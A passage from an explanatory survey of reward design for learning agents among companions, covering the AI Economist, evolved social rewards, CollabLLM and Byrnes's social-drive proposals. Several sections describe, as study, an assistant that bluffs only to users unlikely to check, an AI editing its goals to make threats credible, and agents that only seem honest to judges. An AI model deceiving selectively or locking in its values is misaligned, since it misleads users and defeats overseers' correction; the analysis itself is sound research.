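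- *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that earlier methods settle for a stable but suboptimal policy, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.
- *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the limits on how strongly the environment responds, and looks for a stable mixture of policies, like the one that fictitious self-play finds in rock-paper-scissors.

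### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) searched for incentives while the agents affected by them were still learning. A planner, also trained by reinforcement learning, sets income tax rates in a small simulated economy. Because taxes change how much the agents keep, the planner is in effect editing their rewards.

The agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Each agent's reward rises with income and falls with work. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner sets new tax rates each year and returns the revenue to the agents in equal shares. Its reward is either an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes, or productivity multiplied by equality.

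Training the agents to convergence for each set of tax rates would have taken too long, so Zheng and colleagues trained the agents and the planner together. They introduced the cost of labour gradually, and later the taxes, so that agents that hadn't yet learned to earn money wouldn't stop working. Before the planner began to learn, the agents trained under highly random tax rates. Because they could see the current rates, they learned to respond to many different taxes, and the planner could try new rates without retraining them from scratch. A builder could do the same with companions by giving them the learner's reward weights as an input and drawing those weights at random early in training.

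Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in a simpler economy, where each of 100 agents makes a single choice about how much to work. Emmanuel Saez's formula gives the optimal taxes for this case, and the planner's taxes produced nearly the same welfare. In the full simulation with four agents, the planner's taxes raised the weighted utility by more than 8% and productivity times equality by more than 12% compared with the Saez taxes. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

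The planner achieved this even though high earners learned to game the taxes by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. A designer who tested the taxes on agents with fixed behaviour would not have seen this response.

The Saez formula needs an estimate of how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. In the four-agent economy, the usual statistical method gave an estimate of about 0.87, but the formula produced the highest welfare when the researchers set this number to about 3. They attribute much of the gap to interactions that the formula leaves out. For example, when the planner taxed the most skilled builder more heavily, that agent bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorer agents who sold these materials lost income, although the tax didn't apply to them.

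Thoma and colleagues note that the agents in this kind of simulation are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. If they respond poorly to a tax because they haven't finished learning, the planner may favour that tax for the wrong reason. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare, and may not hold if people respond in ways the simulation leaves out.

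### Predicting the equilibrium

Thoma and colleagues replace the inner training with a neural network that takes a game's payoffs as input and predicts its equilibrium. A second network proposes changes to the game. Because the first network is differentiable, the designer can calculate how a small change in the payoffs would change the equilibrium and use the result to train the second network. For each of three kinds of design problem, including contracts and machine scheduling, they trained one network that handled games with two to sixteen actions per player.

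A game may have several equilibria, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. It uses *correlated equilibria*, in which a coordinator can recommend actions to the players, and picks the most random of them. In the original stag hunt, each hunter tosses a coin to choose between stag and hare. This is an equilibrium because both choices earn 2 on average against a hunter who does the same. But learners in self-play drift away from it towards only stag or only hare. The method is therefore better suited to a designer who can coordinate the players than to one who leaves them to learn by themselves. It applies to games with a single simultaneous move, whereas most social simulations last for many steps.

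*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) also uses gradients to adjust a reward according to the policy it produces, and its method works on tasks with many steps. But its inner level has only one learner, so it doesn't cover other agents that respond to the reward.

### Whose payoff decides which reward survives

The planner in *The AI Economist* judges taxes by their effect on everyone. An outer loop that judges each reward by the payoff of the agent using it can reach the opposite result. Take again the mixed population from the population-based training (PBT) example, in which a share q of the learners cooperate (w = 0.7) and the rest defect (w = 0). In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, their average scores are:

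| How the program scores a reward | w = 0 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent's own payoff | 1 + 4q | 3q |
| By the pair's total payoff | 2 + 3q | 5 + q |

With the same agents and games, the first method always favours w = 0 and the second always favours w = 0.7. If the designer instead gives both players in each game the same reward, w = 0.7 wins by 3 to 1 even on the agent's own payoff, as it does among copies of the learner.

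*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested these ideas in Cleanup and in Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. A population of 50 agents played in groups of five. Each agent's training reward was its own score plus the output of a small *reward network*, which took the recent scores of all five players as input. Reinforcement learning trained the policies, while a slower evolutionary process copied and altered the reward networks.

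In the basic version, each agent had its own reward network, and evolution selected the policy and network together based on that agent's score. In the shared version, the reward networks formed a separate population. For each game, the program drew one network and gave it to all five players. Evolution still selected each policy based on its own player's score, but selected reward networks based on the group's total. Because the networks were repeatedly paired with new policies, they couldn't specialise in one.

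Wang and colleagues also compared random matchmaking with assortative matchmaking, which ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and put those of similar rank in the same game. In Cleanup, for instance, an agent's rank depended on how often it had recently cleaned the river.

| Matchmaking | Reward network | Group's total score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
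| Random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | About the same as with random matchmaking |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high in both |
| Random | Shared by the group | As high as the line above |

In Harvest, a group scores 400 if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Individual reward networks helped little with random matchmaking because evolution tended to make them selfish. With assortative matchmaking, an agent that developed a more cooperative reward got more cooperative companions, so its own score could rise too. The shared networks did as well without assortative matchmaking, and matched a hand-designed fairness reward from earlier research.

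The shared version separated the two populations, but it also changed which agents used the reward and how the reward was scored during evolution. In the prisoner's dilemma, either sharing the reward or scoring it by the pair's total is enough to favour cooperation. The experiment doesn't show which of these two changes mattered in Cleanup and Harvest.

In Cleanup, the evolved reward only had to make other agents' success rewarding, while Harvest seemed to need a more complicated reward that also discouraged overuse of the apples. A reward that works in one social world may need changing in another. The agents also knew one another's exact scores, which they would rarely know outside a simulation. Since all five players in a game shared a reward network, no network was tested during evolution on whether it would protect an agent from players with a different one.

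### When the others can observe the reward

Economists have studied the closely related question of whether evolution will leave only people who care solely about their own material payoff, if people who earn higher payoffs become more common. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that it will not in almost every game with continuous choices, provided that players can observe one another's preferences. For almost any kind of bias, some amount of it in one direction or the other raises a player's material payoff. The bias could be concern for others, but it could also be spite or overconfidence.

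The two firms in the section on opponent shaping can illustrate why. The price is again 12 minus their total output, and without any bias each produces 4 units and earns 16. Suppose the designer of one firm adds a bonus of 0.3 per unit to its reward, but still measures its earnings without the bonus. The firms now settle at 4.2 and 3.9 units, and the firm with the bonus earns 16.38. This gain has a direct and an indirect part:

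- Producing 4.2 units while the rival still produces 4 costs the firm 0.04.
- The rival's cut from 4 to 3.9 units then adds 0.42.

The direct loss is tiny because the firm was already at its best output, and a small change near a maximum makes almost no difference. The effect of the rival's response isn't limited in this way, so it outweighs the loss when the bias is small enough and in the right direction. The best bonus is 3, which earns the firm 18, the same as using LOLA did. If both designers choose the best bonus in response to each other, both settle on 2.4 and each firm earns only 11.52, as when both used LOLA. Selecting rewards by individual payoff can therefore lead to biased rewards that leave everyone worse off.

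The proof doesn't cover games with a few discrete actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner still defects when w rises from 0 to 0.1. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, study games of this kind. They find that if players can observe one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If players can't, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the material game, and any equilibrium in which each player would lose by switching is stable. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore stable when players can't observe one another's preferences, but not when they can.

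Observation matters because it allows players to treat newcomers differently. Suppose some newcomers in a population of defectors cooperate with anyone who shares their preferences and defect against everyone else. They get 3 from one another and 1 from the rest, so they do better than the defectors. If they couldn't recognise one another, they would have no safe way to start cooperating. The two firms observe each other but still end up with an inefficient outcome, because their only available bias is a bonus for output, which can't vary with the rival.

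Heifetz and colleagues show, in an example similar to the two firms, that biases survive even if players see each other's preferences with some noise. But the quality of the signal can matter more than how often players receive it. Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare signal can destabilise an equilibrium if it fully reveals preferences. *A Note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that such equilibria remain stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often players receive it.

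An outer loop can make a reward effectively observable without the designer intending it. If the companions retrain for every candidate reward, they learn to respond to the behaviour it produces, even if they never see its weights. A search over rewards for one of the firms would then choose the bonus of 3. But if the firm later meets a rival that doesn't know about the bonus and keeps producing 4 units, the firm produces 5.5 and earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would earn without the bonus. A builder should therefore also measure the chosen reward's payoff among companions that have had no chance to learn about it.

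An agent that can edit its own goals could have the same incentive as the designer. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an advanced AI might change what it values to make its promises or threats credible. The change makes sense only if it leaves the AI better off by its old values, which usually requires that the AI cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe what it values. The argument is theoretical, but it applies the same condition about observation to agents that choose their own rewards.

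### A reward that is almost right

Rewards that are close to the designer's intended goal can still fail badly, so writing them may not avoid the search. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example. Two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their part of a service, and the whole service is only as good as the worse part. The designer wants the highest overall quality. Each agent's reward is the overall quality, plus 4 if its own part is the worse one, or plus 2 if both parts are equally good.

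If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other gets 6. The other agent can then do better by dropping to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each a reward of 2 and the designer the worst possible service. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms would reach this equilibrium.

An agent that undercuts by one level loses 1 in overall quality and gains half the bonus. If the bonus is below 2, agents no longer gain by undercutting, and it becomes an equilibrium for both to choose 7. But with more finely spaced levels of quality, an even smaller bonus would cause the same collapse. So the distance between a reward and the designer's goal is a poor guide to the behaviour the reward will produce.

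Rewarding each agent partly for the other's payoff can also remove the incentive to undercut. Undercutting by one level raises an agent's own payoff by 1 but lowers the other's by 3, so it stops being worthwhile if the reward includes more than a third of the other's payoff. But for any such weight below 1, both agents choosing 0 is still an equilibrium, as is every other matching pair of qualities, so the agents could reach a good outcome but might not.

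A method called *potential-based reward shaping* can influence which equilibrium the agents reach without changing which equilibria exist. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with opponent shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this bonus to an agent's reward when the world moves from s to s′:

- F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the agent gets a bonus for reaching a state with a high potential, it pays the bonus back when it leaves. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses cancel except for the first term:

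- F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + ⋯ = −Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, or stays within fixed limits in an episode that never ends, the total bonus depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy. The bonus therefore can't change any agent's best response, whatever policies the other agents follow, and the game has the same equilibria with the bonus as without it.

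The bonus can still affect learning. Suppose the hunters walk to a forest to hunt stag or to a field to hunt hare, and the forest has the higher potential. Each hunter receives a bonus on entering the forest, well before it finds out whether the hunt succeeds. Early in training, this may bring both hunters to the forest often enough to discover that hunting stag together earns more reward than hunting hare. But if they learn to hunt hare first, the bonus gives neither a lasting reason to switch alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with w = 0, the bonus can't help, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

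## When the reward comes from the other agents' reactions

In most of the methods so far, the designer chooses which outcomes earn the learner a reward. The assistant in the first section instead earned a point whenever a simulated user thanked it. Letting other agents' reactions determine the reward is tempting for teaching social skills, because most people would struggle to write down the rules of tact but notice at once when somebody breaks them.

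Suppose the companions show reaction b with probability c(b | s, a) when the learner takes action a in state s, and the designer's code converts that reaction into the number g(b). The learner's average reward for the action is:

- r(s, a) = Σ_b c(b | s, a) · g(b)

If the companions' standards change, c changes, and so does the learner's reward function, even though nobody has edited the code. The learner can therefore get more reward either by doing what its companions like or by changing what they like.

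An invented example shows how changing standards can favour the worse assistant. An assistant can give cautious answers, which are right 90% of the time, or bold ones, which are right 60% of the time. At first, users thank it for 70% of the cautious answers and 60% of the bold ones, so it learns to be cautious. In another training run, it gives bold answers early on by chance. Users get used to them and start thanking it for 80% of the bold answers and only 50% of the cautious ones, so it stays bold. The bold assistant collects more reward than the cautious one, 0.8 per answer instead of 0.7, but is right less often. Accuracy is the material payoff here, so the designer has to compare the two assistants on accuracy.

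### Norms learned from public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn what their group punishes and then join in punishing it. In their simulated worlds, an agent can zap another agent within range with a beam that punishes it. Firing the beam counts as disapproval, and holding back when the other agent is in range counts as approval.

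Each agent receives a record of every opportunity to punish in the group: who could have punished whom, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired. Agents change colour according to their recent behaviour, so what the potential punisher saw is enough to indicate how the other agent had been behaving. The researchers compare this to seeing a child with chocolate all over its face and inferring that it ate a cookie.

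From these records, each agent trains a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what another agent has been doing. The agents also have a built-in motivation to punish whatever the group punishes, so punishment reinforces itself. Early in training, agents act largely at random, and by chance some behaviour attracts more zaps than the rest. The classifiers learn this pattern, the agents start to punish that behaviour, and the new punishments strengthen the pattern in the records.

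Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents on two problems where everyone does better if all contribute, but each agent gains by leaving the work to others. The groups developed norms that reduced this free-riding and led the agents to cooperate in the same way. The agents also earned more on average.

The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how much depends on chance. Suppose every agent's reward from the game is its own payoff, but a defector gets zapped with probability d, which lowers its payoff by 4. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 5 − 4d on average instead of 5, so cooperating, which earns 3, is better if d exceeds 1/2. Suppose also that agents punish defection whenever the group has recently punished it more than half the time. If d starts at 60%, it rises to 100% and everyone cooperates, but if it starts at 40%, it falls to zero and everyone defects. The group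 can even learn to punish cooperation if the first zaps happen to fall mostly on cooperators, because the agents are motivated to punish whatever the group punishes.

Vinitsky and colleagues found this arbitrariness in their own model, where a group can settle on a worse norm than one it could have adopted. They point out that human norms are like this too. The similarity makes the model more realistic, but a designer who wants a particular norm can't rely on the mechanism alone to produce it.

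The method has a practical advantage over many earlier ones because it doesn't require agents to see one another's rewards. Competing car companies may refuse to share their cars' reward functions, and people can't publish theirs, but both people and self-driving cars can honk. The researchers imagine a shared database of honks that would let a car adapt to the driving customs of a new city. They also note that a designer may want to change one agent's reward without disturbing the wider system. Public sanctions help because the designer doesn't have to announce the change, though the other agents will still respond to any new behaviour.

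### How a custom reaches newcomers

Once a group has a custom, new members can learn it from the reactions of the old ones. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a pecking order. Its agents play the game of Chicken in random pairs, each choosing "hawk" or "dove". A hawk gets 5 against a dove, which gets −2. Two doves get 0 each and two hawks get −10 each. An agent observes only which opponent it faces.

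The researchers trained 300 populations of six agents. Within each pair, one agent learned to play hawk and the other to give way, and these relationships formed a hierarchy. The populations settled on 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. In a strict hierarchy, the top agent gets a reward of about 5 per game and the bottom one about −2, although both have the same reward function. When the researchers added noise to the agents' view of who their opponent was, the hierarchies weakened.

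The researchers then moved a few experienced agents into a group of untrained ones and trained the newcomers. Each newcomer took the identity number of the agent it replaced, so they could check whether the old relationships returned. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched the original hierarchy. Random relationships would match 50% of the time.

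Rachum and colleagues attribute this to punishment. An experienced agent plays hawk against its subordinates, so any subordinate that plays hawk in return loses 10. But the newcomers also reproduced relationships that neither of the experienced agents had taken part in, probably because they generalise. A newcomer that has to give way to the experienced agents may give way to other newcomers too, while one that the experienced agents give way to becomes aggressive. In a strict hierarchy, there is a 50% chance that at least one of two randomly chosen experienced agents ranks between any given pair of newcomers. If the newcomers always got those pairs right and guessed the rest, they would match 75% of the relationships on average, which is close to the measured figure.

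The researchers suggest that the newcomers could teach a third population, and so on indefinitely, but they didn't try it. If each handover kept 80% of the relationships and the errors were independent, the match with the original would fall to 68% after two handovers and 54% after five. Later populations might still have firm hierarchies, but those hierarchies would have almost nothing to do with the original.

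A designer who changes a learner's reward but keeps some of its old companions may carry the old customs into the new experiment. Replacing all the companions avoids this. But if the old customs were good, keeping two or three experienced agents could be an easy way to preserve them.

### Training an assistant with simulated users

In these small worlds, a reaction is a zap or a hawk move. When a language model trains as an assistant, the reaction is whatever the user writes next. Many training methods ignore that reply and score each response on its own. This discourages the assistant from asking questions, because a question by itself does nothing for the user, even if the user's answer would save an hour of work.

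Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a response by the conversation that follows it. They use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person with whom the assistant is training. The procedure is:

1. The assistant writes a possible response.
2. The simulated user, which has a goal to pursue, replies, and the two continue for a limited number of turns.
3. The program scores the whole conversation and repeats the simulation to get an average.
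4. Training makes the assistant more likely to write responses with high average scores.

The score for a conversation is:

- R = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's score

Task success comes from comparing the final result with a reference, such as the known answer to a math problem. Tokens are the pieces of text the user reads and writes, and λ sets the penalty for each. The judge is another language model, which rates qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1.

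Suppose, in an invented case, that somebody asks for a wedding speech without mentioning who is getting married. The assistant can write a draft straight away, or ask about the couple first. With λ = 0.0001, the simulated conversations might score as follows:

- draft first: 0.4 for success − 0.3 for 3,000 tokens + 0.5 from the judge = 0.6
- question first: 0.7 for success − 0.2 for 2,000 tokens + 0.8 from the judge = 1.3

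A judge who saw only the first response might well prefer the draft. Wu and colleagues found that looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than rewarding the immediate response. Looking up to three turns ahead generally worked better than looking one ahead.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to help with editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini simulated the users. The table compares the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and one of the best versions they trained.

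| Measure | Original | With instructions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share passing the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Interactivity improved the most, but this is the least surprising result because the reward included a language model's assessment of the conversation and a language model also graded the test. The task scores are better evidence because they depend on reference answers, but they rose less and started from a low base.

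Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write documents with either the new assistant or one trained in the usual way. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the new assistant and spent 10.4% less time. So the habits the assistant learned from simulated users were useful to real ones, at least for writing. The study with real users didn't cover code or mathematics.

Each simulated user receives a specific goal, such as an existing article to reproduce, so a good question always has an answer. Wu and colleagues note that real people, by contrast, often start a conversation with only a vague idea of what they need. An assistant trained with users who always know their goal may ask a person for details that the person hasn't thought about yet. A builder could give some simulated users incomplete goals and let them settle the rest after seeing a draft.

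### When the user's approval is the reward

In *CollabLLM*, the simulated user's reactions affect what happens next, but task success is judged against a reference answer fixed in advance, so an assistant that talked the user into accepting a wrong answer would still lose the points for task success. Much of what people ask an assistant, such as advice about a quarrel or a career, has no reference answer, and the user's approval is the obvious substitute.

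An invented example shows what can go wrong. An assistant faces a question that it can't answer. If it admits this, half the users approve. If it bluffs, the reaction depends on the user:

| User | Share of users | Approve of an admission | Approve of a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the answer | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Takes it on trust | 10% | 50% | 100% |

An assistant that treats everyone alike gets 0.5 for admitting ignorance and 0.28 for bluffing, so it learns to be honest. But if it can tell from the conversation which kind of user it has, it earns the most, 0.55, by being honest with users who check and bluffing to those who don't. A designer who measures only the average would see approval rise and find the assistant honest nine times out of ten. The designer has to measure honesty separately for each kind of user to find that users who don't check never get an honest answer.

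Looking further ahead can make this worse. In *CollabLLM*, it allows training to reward a question that helps three turns later. If approval is the whole reward, the same method can also reward an assistant for making a user more trusting over three turns and then bluffing in the fourth. This would be opponent shaping, with the user as the slowly adapting companion.

The simulated users determine whether the assistant can learn this in training. If their trust never changes, the assistant cannot practise winning it, but is also not penalised for trying. If they become more trusting whenever the assistant sounds confident, training will teach it to sound confident. A designer could instead let simulated users discover later that a bluff was wrong and withdraw their approval, so that the reward also depends on what happened after the conversation.

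### Giving the agent social drives

People also learn from approval, yet many remain honest even with people who would never check. Some alignment researchers hope to copy whatever makes this possible. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) starts from the theory that human social behaviour depends on innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply rewards to the parts of the brain that learn. If researchers could work out what those circuits do, they could write something similar into an AI's reward function.

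His main example is the drive to feel liked or admired. He believes it is innate because children want admiration from a very young age, even when they gain nothing else by it. He also points out that people care whose approval they get. He would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career. A reward based on this drive would therefore give more weight to approval from people the agent admires.

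To write such a reward, the programmer needs a way to detect approval. This was easy in the simulations of Vinitsky and colleagues, because the rules of the world defined which events were sanctions. But suppose an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. You know this only through a pattern of activity in a brain that learned about Rita, politics and insults from experience. Your genes can't specify in advance which pattern means "Rita thinks I'm stupid", and a programmer has the same difficulty with an AI that learns its own concepts. Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding problem*.

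As part of his answer, he proposes that thinking about someone else's feelings partly activates the same circuits as having them. When you see a man get punched in the stomach, you cringe a little, because the thought overlaps with the thought of getting punched yourself. An innate circuit could use this faint reaction as a sign of what the other person feels, without interpreting the rest of the brain's concepts.

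Such a signal can have bad effects as well as good ones. The same faint sense of another person's happiness could produce pleasure in a friend and envy in a rival, depending on how the circuit responds. Byrnes sketches these as possible mechanisms, and he supports them mostly with introspection and their fit with his wider theory of the brain.

Unlike a rating, this kind of reward depends on what the agent believes about its companions. It can operate when nobody is present, as when a person feels ashamed at the thought of what a friend would say. The agent can't lower an imagined judge's expectations by how it treats that judge, but the judge's standards can still change as the agent's beliefs change.

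A gosling solves a simpler version of this problem by *imprinting*. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, it learns what its mother looks like, and from then on it follows whatever matches. In Byrnes's model, the circuit that recognises the mother stops learning after this period, so later experience can't alter it. A designer could similarly freeze what an AI recognises as approval. But goslings sometimes imprint on the wrong object, such as a boot, and if the AI had learned to recognise the wrong thing as approval, freezing would make that mistake permanent too.

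### Being honest and seeming honest

In early 2026, Byrnes revised his account of which drives to copy. He now thinks the drives behind compassion are at least partly separate from those behind feelings such as schadenfreude, so designers might strengthen the first and weaken the second, though with side effects that are hard to predict. He concentrates on two rewards. Sympathy Reward makes the agent feel good when others feel good, but he warns that on its own it could produce an AI that drugs everyone into happiness. He thinks Approval Reward can restrain Sympathy Reward by leading the agent to respect social norms and take pride in its own conduct.

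His main worry about Approval Reward is that an AI may learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. A companion can react only to how the agent seems, so an undetected lie and the truth can earn the same approval. Suppose a lie earns an extra reward of 1 but loses 5 if the companion notices. Telling the truth then earns more reward on average as long as the companion notices more than a fifth of the lies. An agent may learn honesty among companions that catch half its lies, and have no reason to stay honest once they catch only one in ten.

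He therefore hopes to base honesty on an innate dislike of confusion and an enjoyment of understanding things, both independent of anyone's approval. The agent would come to admire others who explain things clearly and truthfully, and would then take pride in doing so itself. He thinks some people, including himself, became scrupulous about honesty in roughly this way. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis about human development in an AI. He prefers the plan to the alternatives but still expects it to fail.

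A volunteer project called aintelope began in 2022 to test in simulation whether a few simple instincts could produce complex behaviour in one agent and, later, considerate behaviour in a group. In the first months, the volunteers built a toy world and a simple learning agent. By early 2024 they had added a savanna environment and support for several instincts at once, and had run experiments on how quickly agents learn. They had not yet announced a result about considerate behaviour in groups.

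### Keeping the judges outside the simulation

Another way to avoid this circularity is to have people judge the agents and hide the judgments from them. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell proposes that agents grow up in simulated societies while panels of people watch how they treat one another and score them. The scores stay outside the simulation, so an agent can't use them to learn how to please its judges.

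The agents wouldn't know that they live in a simulation. They would grow up in worlds without computers, often with magic in place of technology, and would have no access to the internet or other human knowledge that might reveal it. If an agent believes that a god will reward good behaviour after death, it has a selfish reason to behave well, and the judges learn less about what it cares about. The essay therefore favours worlds where such beliefs don't arise.

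In the final test, one agent gains power over its whole world and must choose between keeping that power and giving up its own life to bring back and empower everyone else. The experimenters could also copy the other agents out of several finished worlds and ask which world they would like to return to. Their reactions would then help measure the outcome when it is too late for the agent that gained power to respond to them.

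In these designs, an agent starts out selfish, learning by trying to increase its own influence over the world, and only later shifts to helping others achieve what they want. The essay therefore predicts low scores early in an agent's life, and it describes managing this shift as one of the main difficulties.

Withholding the scores protects each run, but the developers still use them to choose which designs to develop further. This is an outer loop like those in the last section. Over many rounds it could favour designs whose agents merely look considerate to the judges, though it uses far less information than direct training does. The essay proposes letting the judges inspect agents' thoughts as well as their actions, which should help if the judges can interpret them correctly.

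The size of the world also limits what such a test can detect. A simulated village may expose an agent that exploits its neighbours, but it can't show how the agent treats members of distant groups. An agent that behaves modestly where there is little to gain might be more ambitious in a world with more resources. Adding people and resources makes the test more informative but more expensive.

### Where the first good companions come from

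All these proposals need companions that react roughly as a decent person would. Real people are the obvious choice, but they are slow. If an AI could learn a thousand times faster than a human, it could get through 20 years of experience in about a week. Even a thousand hours of live conversation would add six weeks, unless many copies of the AI talked to different people at once and pooled what they learned.

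A natural suggestion is therefore to raise the AI in a simulated loving family. Byrnes, who has debated this idea online with several readers, objects that it assumes a solution to the problem it is meant to solve. To simulate a parent with human values, the designer has to know how to build an agent with human values, and a designer who can do that doesn't need the simulation. Starting with imperfect parents doesn't obviously help, because their children would pick up their imperfections and add new ones, and each generation could end up further from human values than the last.

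One reply is that each generation could serve as the companions for the next, while people supervise by checking the rewards and the state of the simulated world instead of judging every action. Another is to train the first companions to imitate recordings of people, such as players of cooperative online games or children in team sports. These companions wouldn't teach an AI everything people value, but they might teach it to take turns, share and treat others as it would like to be treated. The person who suggested this doubted that it would work if taken literally.

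Byrnes leans towards letting the AI learn largely by watching people, for example in videos. Videos can play at any speed, and people can label them to show whom the AI should admire. The people in a video can't respond to the AI, so its behavior can't lead them to approve of something worse. But like the cars in replayed traffic, they can't show the AI how anyone would react to what it does.

Simple arithmetic shows how much a source of human data could help against drift. Suppose a single number describes how far a generation's values are from human ones, with 0 as a perfect match. Each generation copies the last with an independent random error, whose standard deviation is 0.05. The errors partly cancel, so after n generations the typical distance is 0.05√n, which is 0.5 after 100 generations. Now suppose that training also pulls each generation 20% of the way back towards human data:

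- xₙ₊₁ = 0.8xₙ + error

The typical distance then levels off at 0.05/√(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.08. So even a modest pull would contain errors of this kind.

The result assumes that the errors are equally likely to go in either direction. If each generation is also 0.02 more inclined to flatter than the last, on the same scale, the average distance after 100 generations is 2 without the pull and about 0.1 with it, so the pull no longer brings the average back to zero.

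The other assumption is that the human data are sound. If the data are off by 0.3, perhaps because people behave differently in games than elsewhere, the pull towards them moves every generation towards that same error. Human supervisors have the same limitation, since they can only correct the errors they notice, and they might even welcome some errors, such as a taste for flattery.

### What later experience can undo

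Suppose the designer solves these problems and the AI leaves its simulated family with good values. If it keeps learning, the real world becomes part of its training. In January 2026, Byrnes added a section on this to his earlier proposal, comparing the designer to a parent. Parents can shape how a child behaves at home, but a child who then lives for years in a distant city often settles into whatever habits suit life there. Likewise, the behavior of an AI that keeps learning may come to depend on its reward function and the real world, and hardly at all on the simulation where it was first trained.

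This is a reason to spend more effort on the reward than on the other agents. The reward would still depend on those agents, though, because an AI with a drive for approval would keep learning from whoever approves of it. If it learned honesty from simulated users who checked its answers and then spent years with people who don't check, their reactions could gradually replace what it had learned.

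Byrnes himself considers the comparison oversimplified. People who grow up in different cultures have different moral views as adults, and severe neglect in childhood can do lasting damage. An AI might also act on its early values before experience could change them, by doing something irreversible or editing itself to make those values permanent. In that case, the companions it trained with would matter a great deal, and any mistake they had taught it would be much harder to correct.

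## Testing the agent with others it has not met

A high training score shows that the learner does well with the companions it trained with. It is weak evidence of how the learner will do with others, because training adapts the learner to those companions and, in self-play, adapts them to the learner too. Ni and colleagues explain that agents that learn together practise only the situations they lead each other into, and an unfamiliar agent leads them into different ones.

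They illustrate this with a signalling game. Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −1, and either player can skip the round for 0. Bob sees the number afterwards. A pair that trains together can agree on a code and score 16 over 16 rounds. Suppose Bob then meets an Alice from another training run, whose code is random. If he sticks to his own code, he guesses right a quarter of the time and averages −8 over 16 rounds, which is worse than skipping every round. A more flexible Bob would score the same 16 in training, but he would use the numbers he has seen to work out the new Alice's code.

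A builder can look for such failures with five tests, ordered roughly by the resources they require. In each, the builder keeps the learner's policy fixed and measures material payoff.

| Test | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Cross-play between separate training runs | Habits that only work with partners from the same run |
| Held-out companions | Trouble with behaviour that never came up in training |
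| A search for the most harmful companion | Weaknesses that ordinary companions rarely trigger |
| Companions retrained under the changed reward | Gains and losses that appear once the others adapt |
| People | Failures that no simulated companion causes |

### Cross-play between training runs

Cross-play costs little, because a careful builder trains each design several times anyway. Lanctot and colleagues run the same experiment with different random seeds and pair each run's first player with every run's second player. They enter the two players' total reward in a matrix. An invented example with three runs looks like this:

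| | Player 2, run A | Player 2, run B | Player 2, run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, run A | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Player 1, run B | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Player 1, run C | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The diagonal shows partners that trained together. *Joint-policy correlation* is the dependence on familiar partners that such a matrix reveals. To measure it, Lanctot and colleagues take the average D of the diagonal and the average O of all the other entries, and calculate the proportion of reward lost:

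- loss = (D − O) / D

Here the loss is (20 − 5)/20, or 75%. In laser tag, agents that learned independently lost nearly as much on the largest map, but less than half as much on the smallest. The table compares them with agents trained by the faster variant of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that adds policies to a population one round at a time.

| Game | Training | Own partners | Others' partners | Loss |
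|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | Independent | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, smallest map | PSRO variant | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | Independent | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Laser tag, largest map | PSRO variant | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
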